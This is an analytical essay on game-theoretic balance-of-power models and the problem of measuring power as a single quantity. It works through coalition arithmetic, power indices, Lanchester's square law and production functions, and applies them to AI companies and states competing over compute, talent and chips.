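# Measuring the power of AI actors in balance-of-power models

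## The balance-of-power model and its single resource

The balance of power is an old idea in the study of international relations. When independent states compete with no government above them, the weaker ones tend to combine against any state that grows strong enough to threaten them all, and most of them survive as a result. In 1942, Quincy Wright described a system meant to convince every state that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others". Scholars have also used the phrase for a theory of coalitions, a description of how states behave, the aims of foreign ministers and advice on how to keep the peace.

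In the 1980s a few political scientists tried to make the idea of a balance of power precise using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on one another. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a first version of their model in 1986 and, with Gregory Rose, expanded it into a book, *The Balance of Power*, three years later. The core of the argument is in the chapter *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989), which gives the conditions under which purely self-interested states can all survive. The model describes each actor by a single number, its resources, and these numbers alone determine which coalitions can defeat or hold off which others.

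The same arithmetic also works for AI companies, and for states that compete over AI, because they too face rivals who might form coalitions against them. It requires a single number for each actor's power, which is hard to choose. A modeller of nineteenth-century Europe might count soldiers or steel, while a modeller of AI could count chips, trained models, engineers, training data, money or control over chip factories, and these measures may not rank the same actor first. Whichever measure the modeller chooses, the coalition sums illustrate the model and are not forecasts of who will ally with whom.

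### One number for each actor

A game, as Zagare and Slantchev explain in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, is any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more actors and not on one alone. The game that Niou and colleagues study has n actors. Actor i holds resources rᵢ, and everybody's resources together come to R:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R

The basic version of the model describes each actor only by how much of the resource it holds, leaving out geography, ideology and past friendships. In *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, the book's second chapter, Niou and colleagues state one explicit rule, that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. The rule also applies to coalitions, whose power is additive, meaning that it equals the sum of the members' powers regardless of how well they work together. Two actors holding 60 and 50 can therefore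 together beat an actor holding 100.

The remaining assumptions also matter to anyone who hopes to replace the model's variables with real figures. The total R stays constant, so whatever one actor gains, others lose. The resource is infinitely divisible and transferable, so an actor can hand over 30 units, or 0.3 of a unit, and the recipient can use them as though it had always held them. Every actor has complete information, which Zagare and Slantchev define as all the players knowing the payoffs to each. Since the payoffs here are resources, every actor knows everyone's r. Winning uses up no resources, and the winners absorb all that the losers had.

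States in this model both compete for the resource and fight with it. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), a later version of the theory, describes a resource that states try to maximise and that "also measures their ability to overcome adversaries". An actor that wins a war is therefore better armed for the next one, and every actor can foresee this. Most of what follows depends on the resource's dual role. Niou and Ordeshook compare the resulting world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, and the 1989 book goes on to add growth, preventive war, the costs of fighting and geography.

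### Winning, blocking and being essential

A coalition is any group of one or more actors. A winning coalition holds more than R/2, or half of all resources. It is stronger than all other actors combined, so it can attack any of them and win, even if all the others defend the target. An actor that holds more than R/2 alone is predominant, and in this model it can absorb the whole system.

A blocking coalition is a group whose outsiders cannot form a winning coalition without it. Under the more-than-half rule, this means a group with at least R/2, so every winning coalition also blocks, and a group with exactly half blocks without winning. The gap between blocking and winning widens if the modeller sets a higher threshold. If winning takes more than two-thirds of all resources, for example, any group with at least one-third can block. In general, if winning takes more than a share q of the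 total, blocking takes at least 1 − q. Mathematicians often use the term more narrowly. *Block Design Games*, a paper on the formal theory of voting games, defines a blocking coalition as a losing coalition whose outsiders also form a losing coalition. The broader definition is more convenient here because the practical question is usually who can stop something, whether or not they could also push it through.

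A single actor that forms a blocking coalition by itself is called a veto player. One example, from lecture notes at Université Paris-Dauphine, is the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can stop a decision alone.

An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is a winning coalition that stops winning if any one member leaves. This is a much weaker condition than having a veto, which requires belonging to every winning coalition. An actor's survival depends on whether it is essential.

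The idea that minimal winning coalitions are special predates the balance-of-power models. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that in games where one side's gain is another's loss, rational and well-informed players who can pay each other will form only minimal winning coalitions, because any surplus member would take a share of the winnings. Niou and colleagues instead asked which actors belong to such coalitions, and what membership is worth to an actor whose resources others want to divide among themselves.

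### Who survives

They answer that no coalition can eliminate any actor if and only if every actor is essential. If an actor is inessential, some coalition can eliminate it.

If four actors hold 120, 100, 60 and 20 units of the resource, R is 300 and a coalition needs more than 150 to win. Any two of the three largest actors can win together, with 220, 180 or 160. The smallest actor is exposed because adding it never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so its attackers lose nothing by ignoring its offers.

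An essential actor has something to offer because some coalition wins with it and fails without it. Any group that tries to destroy this actor must hold more than half of all resources, as must any winning coalition that includes the actor, so the two always share at least one member. The actor can therefore look for a member of the attacking group who would do at least as well on its side. The hard part of the theorem is proving that a good enough offer always exists. In Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's five-actor example, such an offer is simple to compute.

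The actors, here labelled A to E, hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. R is again 300. There are five minimal winning coalitions:

| Coalition | Resources | Left if its smallest member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 170 | 120 |
| A, C | 170 | 120 |
| A, D | 160 | 120 |
| A, E | 160 | 120 |
| B, C, D, E | 180 | 140 |

Each actor appears somewhere in the table, so all five are essential and the theorem applies. A is not predominant and has no veto, since the other four together can beat it.

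Suppose A and B agree to attack E and divide its 40 units. Together they hold 170 units and everybody else holds 130, so nobody can stop them by force. But if A ended up with more than 150, it would be predominant and B would be its next target. B can see that, so it will not help A past 150. A can therefore gain at most 30 units from a joint attack.

E can offer A those 30 units immediately. This gives A as much as it could have gained from the war, without fighting, and leaves E with 10 units instead of none. The new distribution is 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10.

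The system stops changing here. A holds exactly half the total, which makes it a veto player, because the other four actors together hold 150 and that is not a majority. A cannot grow further either. It would need a partner to win, but any gain would give A more than half and put the partner at its mercy, so no actor will help. E remains essential because A and E together hold 160, a majority that A lacks without E. Size alone does not determine whether an actor is safe, since E is safe here with 10 units, while the actor with 20 units in the four-actor system above was not.

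The trick works for any pair. If actor i is under threat and cedes enough to bring actor j up to half, it gives away R/2 − rⱼ and keeps

rᵢ + rⱼ − R/2

which is positive exactly when i and j together form a winning coalition. E keeps 40 + 120 − 150 = 10. Even A could save itself this way if the four smaller actors turned on it: it could cede 100 to B and survive with 20. The inessential actor in the four-actor system has no such way out, because 120 + 20 comes to only 140, and it could hand over all it owns without bringing the largest actor to the line.

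When power is spread thinly, every pair of actors may hold less than half the total. Five actors with 60 each are all essential, since any three can win and no two can, but one actor cannot raise another to 150 even by giving up everything. If three of them attack, the target has to work with the remaining actor to lure one of the three away. The theorem also covers this case, though the bargaining is more complicated.

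To reach a settlement, E must transfer exactly 30 units to A. If E transfers 29, A holds 149 and still has something to gain from a war. If E transfers 31, A holds 151 and can absorb everyone else, including E. An error of one unit in 300 about A's holdings can therefore end the system, so the settlement depends on complete information and a divisible resource.

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose call a system "system stable" when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty, and "resource stable" when the distribution of resources also cannot change, except through differences in economic growth. The starting distribution in the example was only system stable, because E was in no danger of disappearing but could lose three-quarters of its resources. After the payment, the system is also resource stable. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle 1998), which summarises these models, calls such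 a system "frozen".

### The same numbers under other rules

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reached related conclusions from a game in which the actors move in sequence, no outside authority enforces their agreements, and nobody may hand over resources voluntarily. A victim therefore cannot save itself by giving up resources, but conflict between its attackers protects it. While the victim resists one attacker, the other absorbs resources unopposed, so the first has a strong incentive to change sides before its ally holds more than half of all resources. How much the victim has left depends on how fast an attacker can absorb resources compared with how long the others need to redirect theirs.

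Wagner found that constant-sum systems of two, three, four or five actors can all be stable, that three is the most stable number in a well-defined sense, and that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. He also considered the pre-emptive transfer, which Niou and another colleague had separately pointed out to him. He argued that it works only if voluntary transfers are allowed and the other attacker has no chance to respond. If that attacker can respond, it and the victim will prefer to join forces against a recipient that tries to exploit the offer. E in the five-actor example therefore needs a resource that it can transfer quickly.

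In a later model, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (*Coalition Formation in Political Games*, 2006) also add up the power of a coalition's members and let the stronger group eliminate the weaker. But each person's power, which they liken to guns, is fixed from the start, and the winners divide a separate prize. Nobody can make binding promises about what happens afterwards, so a member of a winning group has to consider whether its partners will turn on it next.

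In one example, four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so winning takes more than 11. The three weaker people hold 12 between them. Any two of them could overpower the third, but those two would then face each other, and the stronger would eliminate the weaker. Knowing this, the three stay together and eliminate the strongest person. Under the rules of Niou and colleagues, which allow power to be transferred, all four people are essential. The strongest could cede 6 units to the person holding 5, bringing that person to exactly 11, and survive with 4. In another example, with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest person is eliminated. That person could also survive if power were transferable, by ceding 1.5 of their 2 units.

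I find no error in either calculation; the disagreement comes entirely from what power is allowed to do.

The two models add up power in the same way but differ in whether an actor can give it away and whether a winner can absorb it.

### Actors and resources when the subject is AI

Putting AI into the model means deciding who the actors are. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a group as a single player if it has solved its internal collective-action problems and has well-defined preferences, which is a reasonable test here. Three kinds of organisation pass it well enough to be worth modelling. States, above all the United States and China, fund, regulate and restrict AI. AI companies build AI models, and those that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, own data centres full of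 chips and rent out access to them. Some organisations, such as Google, fill two of these roles.

The choice of actors affects the model's results even before their resources are measured, because R is the total held by the actors included. If a modeller leaves C and D out of the five-actor example, the remaining three hold 120, 50 and 40. R falls to 210, half of which is 105, so A, whose four rivals could together beat it in the full example, becomes predominant.

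Companies also fit the theory less well than states do. Zagare and Slantchev note that the international system has no overarching authority to enforce agreements, and the balance-of-power models start from that fact. Two companies in one country are subject to courts and regulators that can enforce agreements, and neither company can conquer the other. For a company, elimination would have to mean something like bankruptcy, a takeover or falling permanently out of the race to build leading models. The power resource, which represents an actor's ability to prevail over others, has to be something that affects those outcomes.

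There are six main candidates for the model's single resource. Compute is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips, which developers need both to train models and to run them. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, a chip count scaled to the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with access to them can copy them as a file. Talent means the researchers and engineers who know how to design, train and run such models. Data is the text, code, images, recordings and other material from which models learn. Capital is the money an actor can spend or raise, and it is the easiest of the six to convert into the others. A chip supply chain is the sequence of companies that design AI chips, make the machinery and materials for them, and manufacture and package them. An actor can draw power from it by controlling a chokepoint,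 a stage with so few suppliers that one of them can stop the rest of the chain.

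## Whether power can be a single quantity

A modeller who picks any one of these six resources has already assumed that a single number can represent an actor's power. Political scientists have argued about that assumption for states for decades, and some reject it outright. They disagree about whether power is fungible, meaning that, like money, it can be used for many purposes or converted into other resources. If it is, an analyst can combine a state's army, factories and population into one total, but if it isn't, that total may not correspond to anything the state can do.

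### Waltz's case for one ranking

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the number of great powers shapes how all states behave, so he needed a way to tell which states were great powers. He reasoned that without a world government, each state is responsible for its own survival and draws on everything it has. For example, a state taxes its industry to pay for warships, and it may use the warships to protect its trade. Waltz concluded that nobody can split a state's capabilities into sectors and weigh each one separately. A state's rank depends on how it does on all of these: population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence.

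Waltz did not claim much precision for this ranking. He accepted that capabilities are hard to compare and that the importance of each changes over time, but noted that people mostly agree about who the great powers of any period were. In a later article, Waltz (2000) added that competition among several great powers is more complicated than competition between two, because states are less certain how their capabilities compare.

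Waltz needs only a rough ranking of states by overall power. Even if he is right that states can be ranked this way, the balance-of-power model also requires amounts of power that can be added together. Three states with resources of 60, 25 and 15 have the same ranking as three states with 40, 35 and 25. But the state with 60 is predominant and can absorb the other two, whereas among states with 40, 35 and 25 any two can beat the third, so all three are essential.

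### Baldwin's case against a total

The main opposing argument starts from a definition of power that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957: A has power over B if A can cause B to do something that B otherwise would not do. Baldwin argues in *Power and International Relations* that if power is a kind of causation, "X has power" is as incomplete as "X causes", because both leave out the effect. A claim that an actor has power must therefore specify the power's scope (which parts of other actors' behaviour it can affect) and its domain (which actors it can affect). For example, Japan may have more influence over economic questions than over military ones, and North Korea the reverse.

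The value of the resources that produce power also depends on the situation, just as the value of a hand of cards depends on whether the game is poker or bridge. Bombers loaded with nuclear weapons may be worse than useless when a crisis calls for conventional bombs and the crews have no time to reload. To estimate Guatemala's power, an analyst has to know whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States.

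To rule out a total, Baldwin also needs the premise that adding requires a common unit. Money provides one for purchasing power, since the same euro buys a meal, a haircut or a book. Politics has no comparable standard of value for converting influence over trade into influence over borders. Some resources, such as money, time and information, are useful in more situations than others, but none serves as that standard.

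### How each side replies

Waltz objected that Dahl's definition confuses having power with using it successfully. If power means getting one's way, every failure is evidence of weakness. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, but few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, uses this example to warn against the same confusion, even though he rejects the idea of a single national total.

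This objection is weaker against Baldwin than it may seem, because he allows for potential power, which an actor may never use, so long as the analyst says what it is potential power to do. The United States could have destroyed every city in North Vietnam but could not keep a friendly government in Saigon. Averaging these two facts into one number would hide the second, which decided the war.

Realists also reply that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it, a view Baldwin attributes to Robert Art and Waltz. Baldwin answers that this confuses what a given amount of power can do with what a larger amount can do. Rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's.

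Baldwin is right about the concept, but part of the realist point still holds. A very strong state usually has large amounts of many resources, so it probably has whatever a particular contest requires. In most contests, a total can therefore work reasonably well for comparing the United States with Guatemala, even if no resource is fungible. It is much less reliable for comparing two great powers of similar size, since one may have more ships and the other more soldiers.

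How fungible a resource is also depends partly on how long the contest lasts, which neither position takes much into account. American car factories were of little military use on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but within two years car companies were building tanks and bombers in large numbers. In a war of several weeks, a state fights with the weapons it already has, so Baldwin's warning applies fully. Over several years, it can turn steel, labour and money into weapons, which makes Waltz's practice of counting everything more reasonable.

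Critics of Baldwin's approach object that general theories become nearly impossible if every statement about power must specify who is influencing whom to do what. Baldwin replies that analysts can define the scope and domain as broadly as they like. An architect's materials may be plentiful for a birdhouse but inadequate for a cathedral, and prediction is easier when we know which one the architect plans to build. This reply allows power to be measured by a single number, provided that the number applies to a stated class of contests.

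### The frictionless defence

Niou and Ordeshook anticipated the objection to their single resource, writing that they were under no "delusion" that one commodity measures a state's capability. They wanted to understand the simplest possible world before adding complications, and they defended this method by comparing it with frictionless planes.

The model also meets Baldwin's demand better than a general index of national power does. Its scope is the seizure of resources by force, and its domain is every other actor in the system. Kitchen holds that nobody can measure the various kinds of power on one scale, but names two conditions that would make aggregation possible. The first is that capabilities convert easily into one another. The second is that a single issue dominates international politics, so that analysts can weight every capability by its effect on that issue. The balance-of-power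 model assumes both. Kitchen's objection therefore does not apply to the mathematics, but it does apply once somebody puts real figures into the model.

The comparison with physics is weaker here. A physicist can weigh a block before letting it slide, and its weight is the same on a rough plane as on a smooth one. A modeller of states has no comparable measurement, and can only find out whether a number represents the ability to prevail by looking at who prevails.

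Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) applied their model to real states in two chapters on Europe before the First World War, one on how the great powers formed alliances and the other on how they settled conflicts. In the first, *Great-power alliance formation, 1871–1914*, they concede at the outset that any abstract assumptions about politics on this scale must be partly at odds with what people believe to be true. This gap matters most in the measurement of resources. Whether Italy or Austria-Hungary counts as essential depends on the sums of the powers' resources, but the theory doesn't specify how to measure them. It requires only that the figures can be added together, so figures for soldiers, steel or national income would all be admissible, and a different choice could change which alliances had enough power to win.

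### The Composite Index of National Capability

The measure that scholars of war have used most is the Composite Index of National Capability, which comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars and the states that fight them. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each component, the analyst works out what share of the world total a state has. The state's score is the average of the six shares:

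Cᵢ = (1/6) × (xᵢ₁/X₁ + xᵢ₂/X₂ + … + xᵢ₆/X₆)

Here xᵢ₁ is state i's amount of the first component and X₁ is the world's amount. A state with 10% of the world's military spending, 10% of its soldiers, 20% of its steel, 20% of its energy use, 5% of its people and 7% of its city dwellers has shares that average 12%, so it scores 0.12.

This index fits the balance-of-power model well. All the scores sum to 1, so R is 1 and a coalition wins if its scores total more than 0.5. The scores are also additive, because two states that merged would have the sum of their separate shares. However, the total is constant only because of how the index is calculated. If China builds a steel mill, Britain's score falls, even though Britain has lost nothing it could have used in a war.

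The six equal weights are the weakest part. Nobody derived them from a theory of how states win wars, and they give a third of the index to population. Kitchen calls the selection and weighting of variables in such measures essentially arbitrary, and notes that people check the results by whether they seem right. In a balance-of-power model the weights can decide who survives. Suppose that three states compete and that only industry and soldiers matter:

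| State | Share of industry | Share of soldiers | Score with equal weights | Score with industry at three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 30 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Q | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| S | 10 | 40 | 25 | 17.5 |

With equal weights, any two of the three states can win together, and all three are essential. Once industry counts for more than two-thirds of the index, P passes 50, becomes predominant and can absorb the other two, even though only the weights have changed.

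The data behind such indices can also shift when nothing in the world has changed. In 2014 Nigeria updated the method behind its national accounts, which raised its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, by 89% overnight. As Kitchen points out, no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. Military spending is unreliable because it measures only what goes into an army, so corruption and cost overruns raise the figure without making the army stronger.

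### Beckley's net resources

In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that the usual indicators count a country's wealth and military assets without deducting what it spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. This exaggerates the power of poor, populous countries, because they use much of what they produce to keep their populations alive and governed. He proposes measuring what is left after deducting these costs.

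Nobody has good figures for these costs over two centuries, so Beckley uses a substitute, which is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, he took the idea from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought that a formula combining the two could express a nation's strength. GDP stands for a country's total output. As ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of a book that Beckley published in the same year, explains, GDP per person stands for how efficiently the country can use its output, including in its armed forces. With Y for GDP and P for population, the index is

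Y × (Y/P) = Y²/P

This index squares GDP, which magnifies any errors in it. Nigeria's overnight 89% rise in GDP would have multiplied its score by about 3.6.

The index also doesn't add up as the balance-of-power model requires. For example, a rich country with a GDP of 100 and a population of 10 scores 1,000, and a poor country with a GDP of 100 and a population of 100 scores 100, for a total of 1,100. If the rich country absorbs the poor one, the merged country has a GDP of 200 and a population of 110, and it scores about 364, almost two-thirds less than the rich country scored alone. A merged country's score is never higher than the sum of the separate scores, and it equals that sum only if both countries had the same GDP per person.

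Adding the separate scores may still be reasonable for an alliance, because allies do not take over the cost of feeding and policing each other's citizens. The merged figure is closer to Beckley's reasoning when one country conquers another. The balance-of-power model treats the two cases alike because it assumes that resources count the same whether an ally or a conqueror holds them.

### Britain and China in the Opium Wars

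Beckley uses the Opium Wars to show what gross measures of power miss. China lost the First Opium War (1839 to 1842) even though its GDP and military budget were more than twice Britain's and it had an army of 800,000, while Britain sent about 7,000 troops.

On Beckley's index the order reverses, unless China's GDP was about four times Britain's or more. China had about 400 million people and the United Kingdom about 27 million, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. If China's GDP was twice Britain's, Britain's score on Y²/P was 15/4, or nearly four times, China's. If China's GDP was three times Britain's, Britain's score was 15/9, or about 1.7 times, China's. Historians have to reconstruct national income for the 1840s from scattered records, so the ranking is uncertain.

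The form of the index is a choice as well. An analyst could raise GDP per person to any exponent before multiplying it by GDP. An exponent of zero gives plain GDP, and one gives Beckley's index. If China's GDP was twice Britain's, any exponent above about a third ranks Britain first. Beckley's general point about costs is therefore fairly robust in this case, but it doesn't establish his particular formula.

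The war also doesn't settle which state was more powerful in general. Britain was fighting for trade, compensation and territory on the coast, and it could attack ports and rivers with steamships and modern guns. The treaty that ended the war gave it Hong Kong and opened five ports to its merchants. If Britain had tried to occupy and govern all of China with 7,000 troops, China's 800,000 soldiers and 400 million people would have mattered much more. Beckley's measure fits the war that took place, but GDP might have been a better guide to a war of occupation.

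### Testing the measures against outcomes

Beckley reports that his net measure predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators do. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) ran a broader test of the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, which compares two states' scores on the Composite Index. They found that it did barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, confrontations in which states threaten, display or use force.

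Kenkel and Carroll then built a replacement from the same data. They gave the six components to machine-learning models as separate predictors, rather than averaging them with fixed weights, to find the combination that best predicted who won. According to *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they filled the gaps in the historical data several times over, so that no single guess about a missing figure could determine the results, then trained several different models on the completed datasets and combined the models' predictions. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score gives the chances of each outcome if two particular states have a dispute.

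The new score predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. Carroll and Kenkel also put it into 18 earlier studies that examined pairs of states and controlled for power. It usually improved the fit, both on the data used to estimate the models and on held-out data. Switching to the new score overturned the conclusion of another study, on how power and the distribution of benefits affect the chance of conflict. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power.

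Ten times a very small improvement on guessing can still leave a lot unexplained. Any measure of power can also be expected to do badly on this test, because a state that can see it would lose will often give way before a dispute begins, as the threatened actor in the five-actor example does when it pays off its strongest attacker. The disputes that do happen are disproportionately those in which the two sides disagreed about who was stronger, or in which something other than material strength decided the matter. The capability ratio may therefore be more informative about power in general than its record in disputes suggests. This cannot fully explain the ratio's poor record, though, because the new score did far better on the same disputes with the same data.

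The result partly supports both sides of the fungibility dispute. Steel, soldiers and population do contain information about who will prevail, as Waltz would expect. But the standard way of adding them up discards most of that information, which supports the charge that the weights are arbitrary. The better measure is also a problem for balance-of-power models, because it applies to pairs of states rather than to each state, and the pairwise results may not produce a single ranking. State A might be likely to beat B, and B to beat C, while C is likely to beat A. No set of values r₁, r₂ and r₃ can reproduce that pattern, because in the model any actor can overcome a weaker one.

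The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* argues that the available measures correlate strongly with one another, so the choice among them is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study. That may well be true of studies covering every country, where most of the variation is between very large states and very small ones. But coalition sums depend on close comparisons among a few leading actors. Two measures can correlate almost perfectly across 190 countries and still give different answers about whether the second and third largest can jointly outweigh the first.

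The same chapter shows how much the estimated effect of relative power depends on the question. Its analysis, which uses the Composite Index for 1816 to 2014, finds that the stronger a state is relative to another, the more likely it is to start a confrontation. When the analysis considers only whether a confrontation began, regardless of who started it, more unequal pairs are less likely to have one. The chapter presents the two results as contradictory and acknowledges that the contradiction is unexplained. The results do at least answer different questions, and in both cases the effect on the probability of a confrontation is tiny.

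### Naming the contest

A new measure of power can be judged only for a stated contest. For states, the contest might be a long war for survival, a short naval war or a trade negotiation. None of the six components of the Composite Index measures computing capacity or software, so modellers of AI actors cannot use it unchanged. The published indices of national AI strength, which combine many indicators into one score, raise the same questions about weights.

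AI actors compete over several things at once. Developers compete to train the most capable model and to sell the use of models to the most customers. Governments may want AI for weapons or intelligence, or may want to keep a rival from getting it. The chips a company has already installed directly affect a training race over the next six months. Over ten years, money and engineers matter more, because they can be used to build chips and models that do not exist yet. A government that only wants to stop a rival could succeed by controlling just one chokepoint in the chip supply chain, even if it could not train a leading model itself.

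The meaning of a power score also depends on the contest. Kitchen asks whether advantage in a given domain depends on a state's rank, the size of the gap between states, or the distance from the technological frontier. If customers buy only the best model, advantage depends on rank, so a slight lead matters a great deal. If a military only needs a model good enough to find weaknesses in an enemy's software, an actor a year behind the frontier may have all the power it needs, and doubling its chips may add little.

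Carroll and Kenkel could compare two measures only because historians had recorded who won each dispute. No such record exists yet for competition over AI. A modeller who proposes to use compute or capital as rᵢ should therefore say in advance which outcome the measure predicts, such as which developer will release the most capable model next year, so that others can check the prediction.

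## Four tests for a measure of power

A number that predicts the right outcome may still be unusable as rᵢ, because the balance-of-power model also requires it to be additive, transferable, observable and conserved. The five-actor example, in which A to E hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, shows what goes wrong when a measure lacks one of these properties.

### The scale of the measure

A measure is additive if every coalition's power equals the sum of its members' powers. Suppose the figures above are chip counts, and the modeller decides that each extra chip adds less power than the one before, so an actor's power is the square root of its chip count.

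| | A | B | C | D | E | Half the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 120 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 150 |
| Square root of chips | 10.95 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 18.87 |

If power is measured by chip count, A and B win together with 170, while B, C and D lose with 140. If it is measured by the square root of the chip count, A and B lose with 18.03, while B, C and D win with 20.47. The five actors rank the same in both rows, but in the second row any three actors can win and no two can, so A has no more ways to win than E, which has a third as many chips. If the modeller squares the chip counts instead, A has 14,400 of the 22,600 points and is predominant.

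Since all three scales rank the actors identically, the choice between them has to come from how the contest works. The engineer Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, worked out such a scale for armies. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, an army of x soldiers loses men at a rate proportional to y, the size of the opposing army, and the same is true in reverse:

dx/dt = −cy and dy/dt = −cx

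The difference x² − y² therefore stays constant during the battle, so an army's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 can fight one of 40,000 and then one of 30,000 on equal terms, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join first, they have 70,000 soldiers, and the ratio of fighting strengths is 49 to 25 in their favour.

By the same formula, A could defeat its four rivals one at a time and still have about 79 of its 120 units, but it would lose to all four at once. The total to use for allies is the sum of their squared holdings if they fight separately, or the sum of their holdings if they fight side by side.

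Lanchester recognised that the square law doesn't hold when soldiers fire at an area instead of at individuals. Strength is then proportional to numbers. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the law on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat doesn't follow it and that attack and defence work differently. In a contest like that, measuring an actor's power might take two numbers, one for winning and one for blocking.

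The scale also affects whether actors want to join forces. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas 1998) studies three actors competing for one prize, with a formula that turns their resources into chances of winning. Two of them ally against the third if and only if the formula has increasing returns, and the allies tend to be the two weaker actors.

A common formula makes each side's chance of winning proportional to its resources raised to some exponent. Suppose the three actors hold 40, 30 and 30. With an exponent of 1, each weaker actor has a 30% chance alone. If the two ally, they have a 60% chance of beating the strongest, but must then fight each other for the prize, so each still has a 30% chance. Allying raises each one's chance from 26% to 35% if the exponent is 2, and lowers it from 32% to 28% if the exponent is ½. Garfinkel (2002) suggests that alliances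 may form even without increasing returns (an exponent above 1).

### Power as a production function

Economists call a formula that turns inputs into output a production function. Power can be the output of one. A company that wants to train a leading AI model needs both chips and researchers, and a simple way to express this is

power = √(chips × researchers)

Suppose company F has 100 chips and 10 researchers, and company G has 20 chips and 50 researchers. Each has a power of √1,000, or 31.6, so their sum is 63.2. But if the companies pool everything, they have 120 chips and 60 researchers, and a power of 84.9. Company H, with a power of 70, exceeds the sum of their separate powers but not their pooled power.

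The gap depends on how easily one input can replace the other. The table compares this formula with two extremes, treating one chip and one researcher as equal units:

| How the inputs combine | F | G | Sum | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either replaces the other (power is their average) | 55 | 35 | 90 | 90 |
| Square root of the product | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 84.9 |
| Only the scarcer input counts | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

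The formula even determines which company is stronger, since F is ahead in the top row and G in the bottom one. How far extra chips can make up for missing researchers is an empirical question. With the square root, F's and G's powers would add up exactly to their combined power only if both had the same ratio of chips to researchers.

F and G could also reach 84.9 without a merger. If F lent G 80 chips, G would have a power of 70.7 and F would have 14.1. But G would then be five times as strong as F and able to beat H alone, so F might not want to lend that much. Lending 20 chips would be enough for F and G to beat H together, since F would have a power of 28.3 and G would have 44.7, or 73 in total.

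Kadera and Sorokin's *Measuring national power* also proposes multiplying inputs for states, because the Composite Index of National Capability can show one state overtaking another when it has not. Suppose one state has 60 units of steel and 30 of soldiers, and another has 40 and 70. The index averages each state's shares of the totals, which gives 45% and 55%. If a third state with 300 units of soldiers and no steel joins the comparison, the averages become 34% and 29%, and the first state has overtaken the second although neither has changed.

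Kadera and Sorokin recommend the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and then takes a root. It keeps the second state ahead by the same ratio throughout, but it is not additive. Two states that merge usually score more than the sum of their separate scores, whereas under Beckley's index they usually score less.

Alliances may be worthwhile only when pooling brings an extra gain. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, surveys three-player models in which two players ally only if working together improves their joint chance of winning. Otherwise the drawbacks dominate, because allies have to share the prize and each is tempted to leave the effort to the other. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, found that meaningful alliances form only when the allies' efforts are moderately complementary. They don't form if one ally's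 effort replaces the other's too easily or hardly at all.

Adding up allies' power also assumes that every ally keeps its commitments. Bloch cites an early estimate that only 27% of allies did, and a later one of about 75% that took the exact terms of each treaty into account. If B does not join A, their combined 170 units fall to 120.

### Handing power over

A resource is transferable if an actor can give away any amount t of what it holds, leaving itself with rᵢ − t and the recipient with rⱼ + t. If E can't transfer anything, it can't save itself by ceding 30 of its 40 units to A, and its survival depends on conflict among its attackers.

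Partial transfers can fail too. A recipient may lack the staff or buildings to use everything it receives. If only a fraction f of what E sends is usable, E has to send an amount t that brings A level with everyone else combined:

120 + ft = 180 − t, so t = 60/(1 + f)

When f is 1, E sends 30 units. When f is 0.8, it has to send 33.3 and keeps 6.7. When f is one-half, it has to send all 40. Even at 0.8 the offer is less attractive to A than before, since A ends up with 146.7 units and a war could bring it 150.

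The resource must also be divisible. If E's 40 units come in two blocks of 20, sending one leaves A at 140, still with something to gain from attacking, and sending both makes A predominant with 160. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often an obstacle, because states can usually add money, link the dispute to another issue or take turns. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery would not help E, because tossing a coin between sending one block and two would transfer 30 units on average but leave A able to absorb everyone half the time.

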